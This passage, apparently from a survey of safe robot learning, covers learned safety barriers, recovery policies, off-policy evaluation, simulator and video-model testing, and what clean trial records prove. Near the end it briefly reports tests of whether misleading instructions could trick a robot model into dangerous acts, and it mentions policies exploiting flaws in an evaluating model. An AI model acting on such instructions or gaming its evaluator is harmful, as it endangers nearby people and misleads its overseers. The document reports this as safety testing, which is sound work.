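The cutting task shows that a robot can complete a task while acting dangerously. AIRL completed eight of ten runs, but every run was dangerous because the robot ignored the human arm in its way. With SECURE, no run was dangerous, but ten runs are too few to establish safety. A robot that was dangerous in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing ten without a dangerous one.

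Yang and colleagues also compared a learned barrier with a known correct one on nine million states of a simple simulated system. The learned barrier classified 4.1 percent of the unsafe states as safe. When they reduced the share of nearly dangerous states in the training data too far, the learned barriers became too permissive. The method still performed well with up to half the labels flipped, which is hard to explain. If half the labels are flipped at random and the two classes are equally large, the labels contain no information about which states are safe.

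Safe distances can also depend on the person. Twelve people taught a robot to place a coffee cup while they reached for a book. Ratings were highest when the policy was trained on everyone's demonstrations and the barrier was trained only on the user's own, but the differences were not statistically significant. With a barrier trained on everyone's data, one participant felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found the robot overly cautious.

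### Barriers from a fixed dataset

A safety filter causes its own distribution shift because it changes the policy's commands, which leads the robot to states that the training data may not contain. The barrier function's values are unreliable in states the data doesn't cover. Engineers usually run the filter, label the new states and retrain the filter on them, but this requires testing an unfinished safety system on a dangerous machine.

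Tabbara and Sibai address this with data that contain both safe and unsafe states. They borrow the idea behind conservative Q-learning (CQL), the offline method that lowers the estimated values of untried actions. For each safe state, a learned model predicts the next states x′ that random actions would lead to. Training then lowers

τ · log Σ exp(B(x′)/τ),

a smooth version of the highest barrier value among them, where τ controls the smoothness. States outside the data therefore get low safety scores unless other evidence raises them, and the filter steers the robot back toward familiar ground. In four simulated settings, including a one-legged hopping robot and navigation from images, this kept the system safer than earlier learned barriers with little effect on the task. But the filter relies on a learned model of the dynamics, so it has no formal guarantee.

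Tayal and colleagues object that barriers tied so closely to the data tend to underestimate the truly safe region. Their method, V-OCBF, works out which states lead to harm. Let ℓ(x) be negative if the robot has already failed in state x. Their barrier follows the rule

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max B(x′)},

where the maximum is over the possible actions and x′ is the next state. For the car heading toward the wall, ℓ is still positive, but every action leads to a crash, so B is already negative.

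The maximum causes the same problem as in Q-learning, because it includes actions that the data don't contain. V-OCBF therefore uses an expectile, the asymmetric average from implicit Q-learning, to estimate the best recorded action. Tayal and colleagues report substantially fewer violations than with earlier offline methods. They prove that the robot stays in the safe set at the next step, but only if the barrier has no learning or approximation errors. V-OCBF learns the barrier without a dynamics model, but the filter still needs one while the robot operates.

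### Recovery policies and safe sets

Unlike a filter, which changes one command at a time, a *recovery policy* takes over for as many steps as necessary, for example to bring a tilting robot upright. This resembles a human takeover, except that software determines when to intervene and what to do.

According to Daneshmand and colleagues, *Recovery RL* (2021) uses a separate network to estimate the risk of breaking a constraint, and switches to a recovery policy when that risk crosses a threshold. Another approach is to plan only as far as a state known to be safe. *Learning Model Predictive Control*, cited by Robey and colleagues, collects such states from earlier safe runs and has new plans end in one of them.

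Interventions also affect what the robot learns. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely if a high reward followed it. If the recovery policy chose some of the actions but the algorithm treats them as the learner's own, each update is biased toward the recovery policy's behavior. A common correction divides by the probability that the recovery policy would choose the action. This doesn't work when the recovery policy is a planner that always chooses the same action in the same state, because it has no probability density to divide by.

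SafeExplorer avoids the division. The probability of a run is a product of the learner's action probabilities, the recovery policy's and the environment's. Only the learner's depend on the parameters θ being trained, so the others drop out of the gradient:

∇J = E[(Σ 1(s in R) · ∇ log π(a | s)) · total reward],

where R is the region in which the learner is in control, and 1(s in R) is 1 inside it and 0 outside. The algorithm skips the recovery steps in the sum but counts the reward from the whole run. This gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve performance *with the recovery policy in place*, which may differ from how well the learner performs alone. SafeExplorer also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only when the recovery succeeded.

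The table shows rewards and total falls during training on three simulated robots. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO, so its results here may not apply to the original off-policy method.

| Method | Ant, reward | Ant, falls | HalfCheetah, falls | Go1, falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 259 | 37,600 | 3,899 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 76 | 51,987 | 1,298 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 | 17 | 37,364 |
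| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,530 | 3,586 | 9 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 | 15 | 830 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, 8.7 percent of the recovery attempts ended in a fall. Copying only successful recoveries mattered most there. Without this rule, at most two of ten training runs reached the target reward, while all ten did with the full method. With the recovery policy switched off after training, SafeExplorer's policy still earned far more reward than PPO's and fell about a tenth as often.

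These reductions don't count falls during the recovery policy's own training. When Daneshmand and colleagues included them, the reduction compared with PPO shrank from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. Reusing one recovery policy for several tasks would spread its training falls across them. Weak recovery policies can be worse than none; on another simulated walker, they led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Even 830 falls would be far too many for most real robots.

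### Learning what to avoid from bad runs

Constrained offline learning uses a fixed dataset with recorded rewards and costs, which avoids new falls during training. The tasks in DSRL, a benchmark for such methods, include controlling simulated robots under speed limits, navigating among hazards and driving. But many real recordings don't have a cost label for each action. It is often easier to point to a few bad runs, such as drives through a red light, than to define a cost for every moment.

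Burnwal and colleagues' method, OSIL, learns from a small set of runs labeled as bad and a large, mixed set of unlabeled runs. All of them achieve high rewards, so the main difference is how often they break the safety limits. A network assigns a cost to each action, and C is the total for a run. Training maximizes the probability

exp(C(bad)) / (exp(C(bad)) + exp(C(mixed)))

that the bad run in a pair is the costlier one. If the totals are 3 and 1, this probability is 88 percent. Some of the mixed runs are also dangerous, so individual comparisons can be wrong, but the bad runs cost more on average.

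OSIL then trains a policy to copy the mixed runs while keeping its predicted total cost low. On six DSRL tasks, this policy earned high rewards, and its costs were close to those of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. In one navigation task, safety gradually worsened as the number of bad runs fell from 50 to 5. OSIL cannot reliably learn to avoid a kind of accident that the bad runs don't include. When the labeled runs had low rewards as well as high costs, neither OSIL nor the other methods learned a safe policy, partly because there are many ways to perform badly.

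*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from demonstrations by two experts, one who is safe but may be slow and another who performs well but may be unsafe. It searches for the policy closest to the high-performing expert that uses only state-action pairs the safe expert might also produce. The robot may therefore take a shortcut every time, even if the safe expert takes it only once in a hundred runs. Averaging the two experts' behavior would make the robot slower without making it reliably safe.

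DexDICE decides which pairs are allowed by training a classifier to distinguish the safe expert's data from a larger unlabeled set. It sets the threshold so that the classifier rejects less than a chosen share of the safe examples (1 percent in the main tests).

Each cell in the next table gives the average return, average cost and number of tasks within the cost limit across 38 DSRL tasks. A cost of 1 equals the limit. DemoDICE-S is trained to match how often both experts take each action. TraC is an offline method, used here with estimated reward and cost labels.

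| Tasks | Cloning the high-performing expert | DemoDICE-S | TraC | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.46 / 1.99 / 3 of 21 | 0.27 / 0.68 / 18 of 21 | 0.19 / 0.86 / 14 of 21 | 0.37 / 0.71 / 17 of 21 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.57 / 1.47 / 1 of 8 | 0.46 / 1.02 / 5 of 8 | 0.35 / 0.53 / 6 of 8 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 7 of 8 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.76 / 1.68 / 1 of 9 | 0.33 / 0.28 / 9 of 9 | 0.23 / 0.04 / 9 of 9 | 0.50 / 0.69 / 7 of 9 |

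DexDICE gets more reward than the other cautious methods but is not always safer. It exceeded the cost limit on 7 of the 38 tasks. A task counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit, so individual runs may have much higher costs.

Seo and colleagues also trained a real wheeled robot to drive past two obstacles, using 114 runs by one operator with a joystick, including ten aggressive runs and ten cautious ones. The table gives results from ten trials per method. A violation is a time step spent too close to an obstacle.

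| Method | Reached the goal | Seconds to goal | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 | 3.81% |
| Cloning actions that pass the safety classifier | 6 of 10 | 15.8 | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U, another distribution-matching method | 8 of 10 | 15.9 | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 | 0.00% |

In the first row, the operator drove cautiously in every demonstration, but the cloned policy still came too close to the obstacles. Even when all the demonstrations are safe, a policy's own errors can take it into situations they don't cover.

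Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ideal solution to their problem never visits the unsafe region. The policy that controls the robot only approximates this solution, and it draws actions from a Gaussian distribution, which gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones. Checking each action against the classifier makes forbidden actions less likely but can't rule them out, because in some states no allowed action may exist. The guarantee also assumes that everything within the safe expert's range of behavior is safe.

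### Certifying the whole controller

A guarantee for a barrier or an ideal policy covers only one part of a robot's control system. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (December 2025), Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues try to certify a complete controller by dividing the problem between two layers. The upper layer is a policy trained by imitation, with extra attention to errors that the system would amplify. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that makes the real machine behave like the model used in training, despite disturbances and modeling errors.

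They measure the largest expected distance, at any time during a run, between the real robot and the path the expert would have taken in the model. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the sum of

- the distance between the expert's path and the learned policy's path in the model
- the distance between the learned policy's path in the model and the real robot's path.

The upper layer limits the first distance, and the lower layer limits the second. If the limits are 2 cm and 3 cm, the robot's expected deviation is at most 5 cm. An engineer can therefore redesign the lower layer without retraining the policy.

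The table compares what this guarantee assumes with the assumptions behind three others in this section.

| Guarantee | Dynamics | Sensing | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues: the robot stays in the learned safe set | Known and smooth | Exact state | None |
| V-OCBF: the robot stays in the safe set at the next step | Motion depends linearly on the command; no learning error | Exact state | None |
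| DexDICE: the ideal policy never visits the unsafe region | Same as in the data | Full state | Only those represented in the data |
| Gahlawat and colleagues: limited expected deviation from the expert | Known model plus errors with known bounds | Exact state | Random, with known bounds |

Gahlawat and colleagues make the most realistic assumptions about disturbances, but their guarantee has demanding conditions. The expert must stabilize the model strongly enough that any two runs converge at a known minimum rate. The model must also be accurate along the expert's recorded paths, and its errors elsewhere must have a known bound. An unexpected collision, a broken sensor or a heavier tool could push the errors past that bound, so the robot still needs a way to detect when this happens.

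Their guarantee also limits only the average deviation, so the robot can sometimes stray further. Suppose the expected deviation is at most 5 cm and the expert's path passes 20 cm from a person. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the robot is 20 cm or more off its path at any given moment is at most 25 percent. The true chance may be far lower, but the guarantee doesn't establish that. An engineer who needs the arm to stay half a meter from people still has to enforce that distance separately, with a sensor that can measure it and motors that can stop the arm in time.

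## Testing a policy before it is trusted

Even with a safety filter, an engineer has to find out how well a new policy works. Running it on a dangerous machine to test it creates the risk the engineer wants to avoid. The existing recordings came from operators, scripts and older policies, so they don't show what the new policy would do.

Validation loss is a poor guide to a policy's performance because it is measured only on states that the demonstrators reached. It also penalizes a harmless deviation as much as an equally large one that causes a crash. An engineer who relied on validation loss would have chosen the worse policy both with ChauffeurNet and with Park and Levine's policies.

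*Off-policy evaluation* tries to do better by estimating the new policy's total reward from data that other policies collected.

### Reweighting old runs

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would be likely to produce. If μ is the policy that collected the data and π is the new one, a run's probability under π differs from its probability under μ only through the action probabilities. Dividing the first by the second leaves the weight

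w = Π π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where the product runs over all steps of the run. If G is the total reward of a run, then

average of G under π = average of w · G over runs collected by μ,

provided that μ sometimes takes every action that π might take.

Suppose an operator uses grasp A 80 percent of the time and grasp B 20 percent of the time. A succeeds in 50 percent of attempts and B in 90 percent. The new policy would use A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. Runs with A get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and runs with B get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated success rate is 0.8 · 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 4 · 0.9 = 82 percent, which is what the new policy would achieve.

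### Why the weights fail on long runs

The weights always average 1, but they can vary enormously. As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs are worth about n divided by the average squared weight. If the squared weight averages 1.1 per step and the steps are independent, the squared weight for a 100-step run averages 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so it takes roughly 13,800 recorded runs to match one run of the new policy. For the arm on the workbench, with 1,000 steps per run, it takes about 10⁴¹ recorded runs.

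Even a moderate change in behavior can produce an average of 1.1. This happens, for example, when the data contain two actions equally often and the new policy chooses them 66 and 34 percent of the time. After 100 such steps, a typical run has a weight of about 0.005, and extremely rare runs with huge weights bring the average weight up to 1. A dataset will probably contain none of these rare runs, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

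Human demonstrations cause a more basic problem, because nobody knows the probability that the person would choose each action. Deng, Shin and colleagues note in *RoboFQE* (2026) that robot datasets rarely contain these probabilities. An engineer can estimate them by fitting a model to the demonstrations, but the errors multiply across the steps of a run. If every estimate is 2 percent too low, the weight of a 100-step run is more than seven times too high. The method also fails for a new policy that always outputs one exact motor command, since the recorded command will almost never match it.

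### Adding a value estimate

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a learned Q-function and uses the weights only to correct it. For a single decision, each recorded run contributes

V(s) + w · (r − Q(s, a)),

where V is the average of Q over the actions the new policy would take. Suppose the Q-function correctly values grasp A at 0.5 but undervalues B at 0.7. On its own, it predicts a success rate of 66 percent. In the recorded runs with B, the actual reward is 0.2 higher than predicted on average. These runs make up a fifth of the data and have a weight of 4, so the correction adds 16 points and gives the right answer of 82 percent.

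The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the action probabilities or the Q-function is correct. In a long run, though, the weights still multiply and amplify any remaining errors in the Q-function.

*Fitted Q evaluation* drops the weights altogether. It trains a Q-function toward the target

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the *new policy* would take in the next state s′. The estimate is then the average value of the policy's first action over the recorded starting states. Unlike Q-learning, this method doesn't search for the highest value, so it doesn't favor overrated actions. It still asks about actions the data may not contain, and therefore needs data that cover what the new policy does. It also assumes that the policy's input contains everything relevant to future reward, and that the robot will start work in the same kinds of states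 as in the recordings.

### Approving only clear improvements

An estimate of a policy's performance can be wrong by chance, so some methods change the current policy only when the data support the change strongly enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas and colleagues, 2015) splits the recorded runs into two sets. It uses one set to find a promising new policy and applies importance sampling to the other to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's average reward. The new policy replaces the old one only if the bound is above a required level, such as the old policy's average reward. The test needs separate data because a policy chosen for its results on one set will look too good on that set.

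The chance of approving a policy that falls short is then at most δ, a small number that the engineer chooses. The guarantee requires independent runs, known action probabilities, known limits on the total reward and an unchanged environment. When runs are long, the importance weights vary so much that the lower bound becomes very low and the method nearly always keeps the old policy, which is cautious but means the robot doesn't improve.

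SPIBB, from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), restricts the policy during learning instead. If an action appears in the data fewer than a set number of times for a given state, the new policy must take it in that state with the same probability as the old policy. Suppose the old policy used three grasps 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time in one state, and the data contain them 120, 60 and 20 times. With a threshold of 50, the third grasp keeps its 10 percent, and the other 90 percent goes to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

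With high probability, SPIBB produces a policy that is at most slightly worse than the old one. The original method assumes a finite list of states and a known old policy. Counting how often a state occurs makes little sense with camera images, which almost never repeat. SPIBB handles a rarely recorded emergency stop better than ordinary pessimism because it keeps the stop as likely as it was under the old policy. But both guarantees concern average reward and set no limit on rare harm.

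### Tests on robot data

The strongest early result on a real robot came from *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019), which evaluated policies for QT-Opt's task of grasping objects from a bin. Its score was meant only to rank policies, not to predict their success rates.

Every action in a successful run must have left success possible. Actions in failed runs are ambiguous, because the mistake may have come earlier or later. A good Q-function should therefore give higher values, on average, to actions from successful runs than to recorded actions in general. The SoftOPC score is the difference between these two averages. It requires neither action probabilities nor accurate values. Doubling every value of a perfect Q-function would make its predictions wrong, but the robot would still choose the same actions.

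Researchers used the evaluation method SoftOPC to score 15 grasping policies on 4,000 recorded attempts by a real robot, then tested each policy on a real robot. The policies succeeded in 17 to 91 percent of attempts, and their SoftOPC scores accounted for 91 percent of the variation in success rates. The Q-functions' error on held-out Bellman targets, the counterpart of validation loss, accounted for only 17 percent. Another score, based on advantages, accounted for 74 percent in simulation but only 12 percent on the real robot, so evaluation methods also need testing on real data. SoftOPC works only for tasks that end in success or failure and policies that choose actions by their Q-values, so it can't evaluate cloned policies.

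Deng and colleagues applied fitted Q evaluation to camera-based policies of any kind. Their method, RoboFQE, uses a pretrained vision network to process the images and a vision-language model to label recorded runs as successes or failures. They compared it with video models, which predict what the cameras would show if the policy ran. The table gives the average error in the estimated discounted reward, as a percentage of the true value, on four groups of simulated Libero tasks.

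| Tasks | Longest run (steps) | RoboFQE | Cosmos 2.5-AC (video) | WorldGym (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 24.2 |
| Object | 280 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 22.2 |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 50.0 |
| Long | 520 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 69.2 |

The video models predict each image from the last one they predicted, so their mistakes accumulate. RoboFQE avoids this because it never generates a run. It also had well-suited data, including 25 runs per task by partly trained policies of the same type. The data was less thorough for CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot does five tasks in a row. RoboFQE estimated that the policy would complete all five tasks 54 percent of the time, but the actual rate was 76 percent. The estimate was probably low because the data contained few examples of the situations in which the later tasks begin.

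RoboFQE's estimates for three policies that stacked blocks with a real arm were off by 7.5 percent on average, although the automatic success labels were right only 83 percent of the time. The best video model's estimates were off by 10.3 percent. With so few policies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Simulators that rank well and predict badly

A simulator can run the new policy thousands of times without endangering anyone. Researchers usually check a simulator by testing several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then computing the correlation between the two sets of success rates. The correlation can be perfect even when the simulated rates are wrong. For example, real rates of 90, 80 and 70 percent correlate perfectly with simulated rates of 45, 40 and 35 percent, because the pairs lie on a straight line. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey,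 explains the other common measure, rank violation. It is zero if the simulator never puts two policies in the wrong order, and it counts a wrong order more heavily when the real difference is large.

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong correlations between simulated and real success in six reconstructions of real scenes that the policies had not seen. In tests by *SimFoundry* (2026), however, most policies did poorly in PolaRiS, especially after fine-tuning on real data. SimFoundry's own simulated scenes matched real results more closely, but success rates could still be far off. On a dish-stacking task, two policies that always succeeded on the real robot succeeded in only 34 and 64 percent of simulated runs, and a third succeeded in 40 percent of real runs but no simulated ones. The simulation still ranked the policies in the right order, with a rank violation of zero and a correlation of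 0.88. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the order was again correct.

Tasks that need precision are harder to simulate. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy's real and simulated success rates across many tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when precision tasks were included. The policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf 70 percent of the time in reality but never in simulation.

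These simulators were too pessimistic, which is the safer direction, but others have been too optimistic, as with the feet-jittering policies of Lupu and colleagues. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) likewise warns that a video model that ranks familiar policies well may misjudge a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

A modest number of real trials can correct a success rate estimated in simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs some trials in pairs, with the same starting position in simulation and in reality, and adds the average difference to the simulated result. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 32 times in simulation and 38 times in reality, a difference of 12 percentage points, so the corrected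 estimate is 82 percent. The real trials alone would give 76 percent, but their starting positions were harder than average. As in a doubly robust estimate, most of the estimate comes from predictions, and real outcomes remove the bias. If simulated and real outcomes often disagree from one trial to the next, the correction becomes so uncertain that the simulator adds little.

### Video models as test tracks

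A video model learns from recordings, whereas a conventional simulator requires someone to model every object. The video model receives the current camera images and the policy's next actions, generates the images that should follow, and passes them back to the policy.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared such predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies in nearly the right order but predicted success rates that were too low. The team also edited the starting images to add distracting toys, change the background or replace the object the robot had to handle. The model correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most. In the videos, the policy often reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, which may explain this result.

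Other video models have erred in the dangerous direction, overestimating success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show failed grasps as successes. On the line that best fits their predictions, a policy with a true success rate of 10 percent would appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time. Training on the consequences of alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though this error was measured against a conventional simulator. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each run in 90 real sessions. In both tests, the action sequences came from outside the video model, so its errors could not change the policy's actions.

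Realistic images don't guarantee a reliable test. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether generated runs ended the same way as the real ones. Models that kept the background stable tended to do worse on this measure, partly because a frozen picture is perfectly stable but doesn't respond to the robot's actions. Several models also looked convincing at first but drifted over 40 seconds, with objects turning into different ones.

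### Looking for unsafe behavior

Video models can show hazards too dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes in which a careless action could hurt someone or break something. The robot in the video touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

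This is good evidence that the method can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. But the confirmed examples don't show how many hazards it misses, and an engineer needs to know that before relying on a clean result. The runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact, when an injury would be most likely. A model that shows failed grasps as successes might also show a collision as a near miss.

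Comparing the kinds of failure is more informative than comparing success rates alone. *PlayWorld* (2026) did this with 20 real runs per policy and found that its predicted failures broadly matched the real ones. For real runs, *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simple success label hides large differences in how a robot carried out a task. An arm that sets down the screwdriver gently and one that brushes the person's sleeve on the way would both count as successes.

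### What a clean record proves

Someone eventually has to run the policy on the real machine, starting slowly and with a way to stop it. If each trial independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after n harmless trials.

| Trials without harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm (95% confidence) |
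|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even after 300 harmless runs, a policy could still cause harm in almost one run out of 100. At 180 runs an hour, the arm on the workbench could hurt someone nearly twice an hour. Showing that it does damage less than once in a thousand hours would take about 540,000 harmless runs. Ma and colleagues cite 100 hours of human work for 2,500 test runs of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA. At that rate, one person would need more than ten years to test the arm. A single harmful run would raise the number of runs required by more than half.

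The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Three hundred runs with the same tray and the same careful colleague are weak evidence of how safely the robot will act when a child reaches in. Retraining produces a different policy, so the count starts again. Choosing among many policies by their test records is also misleading. If ten policies each cause harm in 1 percent of runs, and each gets 100 trials, at least one will almost certainly have a clean record.

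Engineers can learn more from each trial by recording how close the robot came to injuring someone. The smallest distance to a person and the highest contact force vary from run to run, so engineers can use them to detect a problem long before the first injury. But estimating an injury rate from these measurements requires assumptions about the rarest cases, for which there are no data.

### What 96 percent success means

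*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96 percent success rate. DeepMind calls this a pilot test.

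This is impressive evidence of success at a task outside the laboratory. Its precision depends on the number of attempts, which the news reports don't give. If the robot succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 99 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 percent to be difficult to achieve, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

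The 4 percent figure measures how often the robot fails at its task, not how often it endangers people. The robot could put a bracket in the wrong slot without hurting anyone, or fill a tray perfectly and hit a worker with its elbow. Even if the pilot had included 1,000 attempts and no injuries, the injury rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent per attempt. At one attempt a minute, that would mean more than one injury in an eight-hour shift.

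DeepMind measured safety separately. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33 percent near obstacles and by 43 percent near people. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 43 percent rise could take a robot from 20 to 29 percent or from 65 to 93. DeepMind also tested whether misleading instructions could trick the system into dangerous acts. Infobae reports that it resisted 99.5 percent of them, while UA.News puts the figure at 98.8 percent. This test doesn't measure how safely the robot moves around people while carrying out a harmless request.
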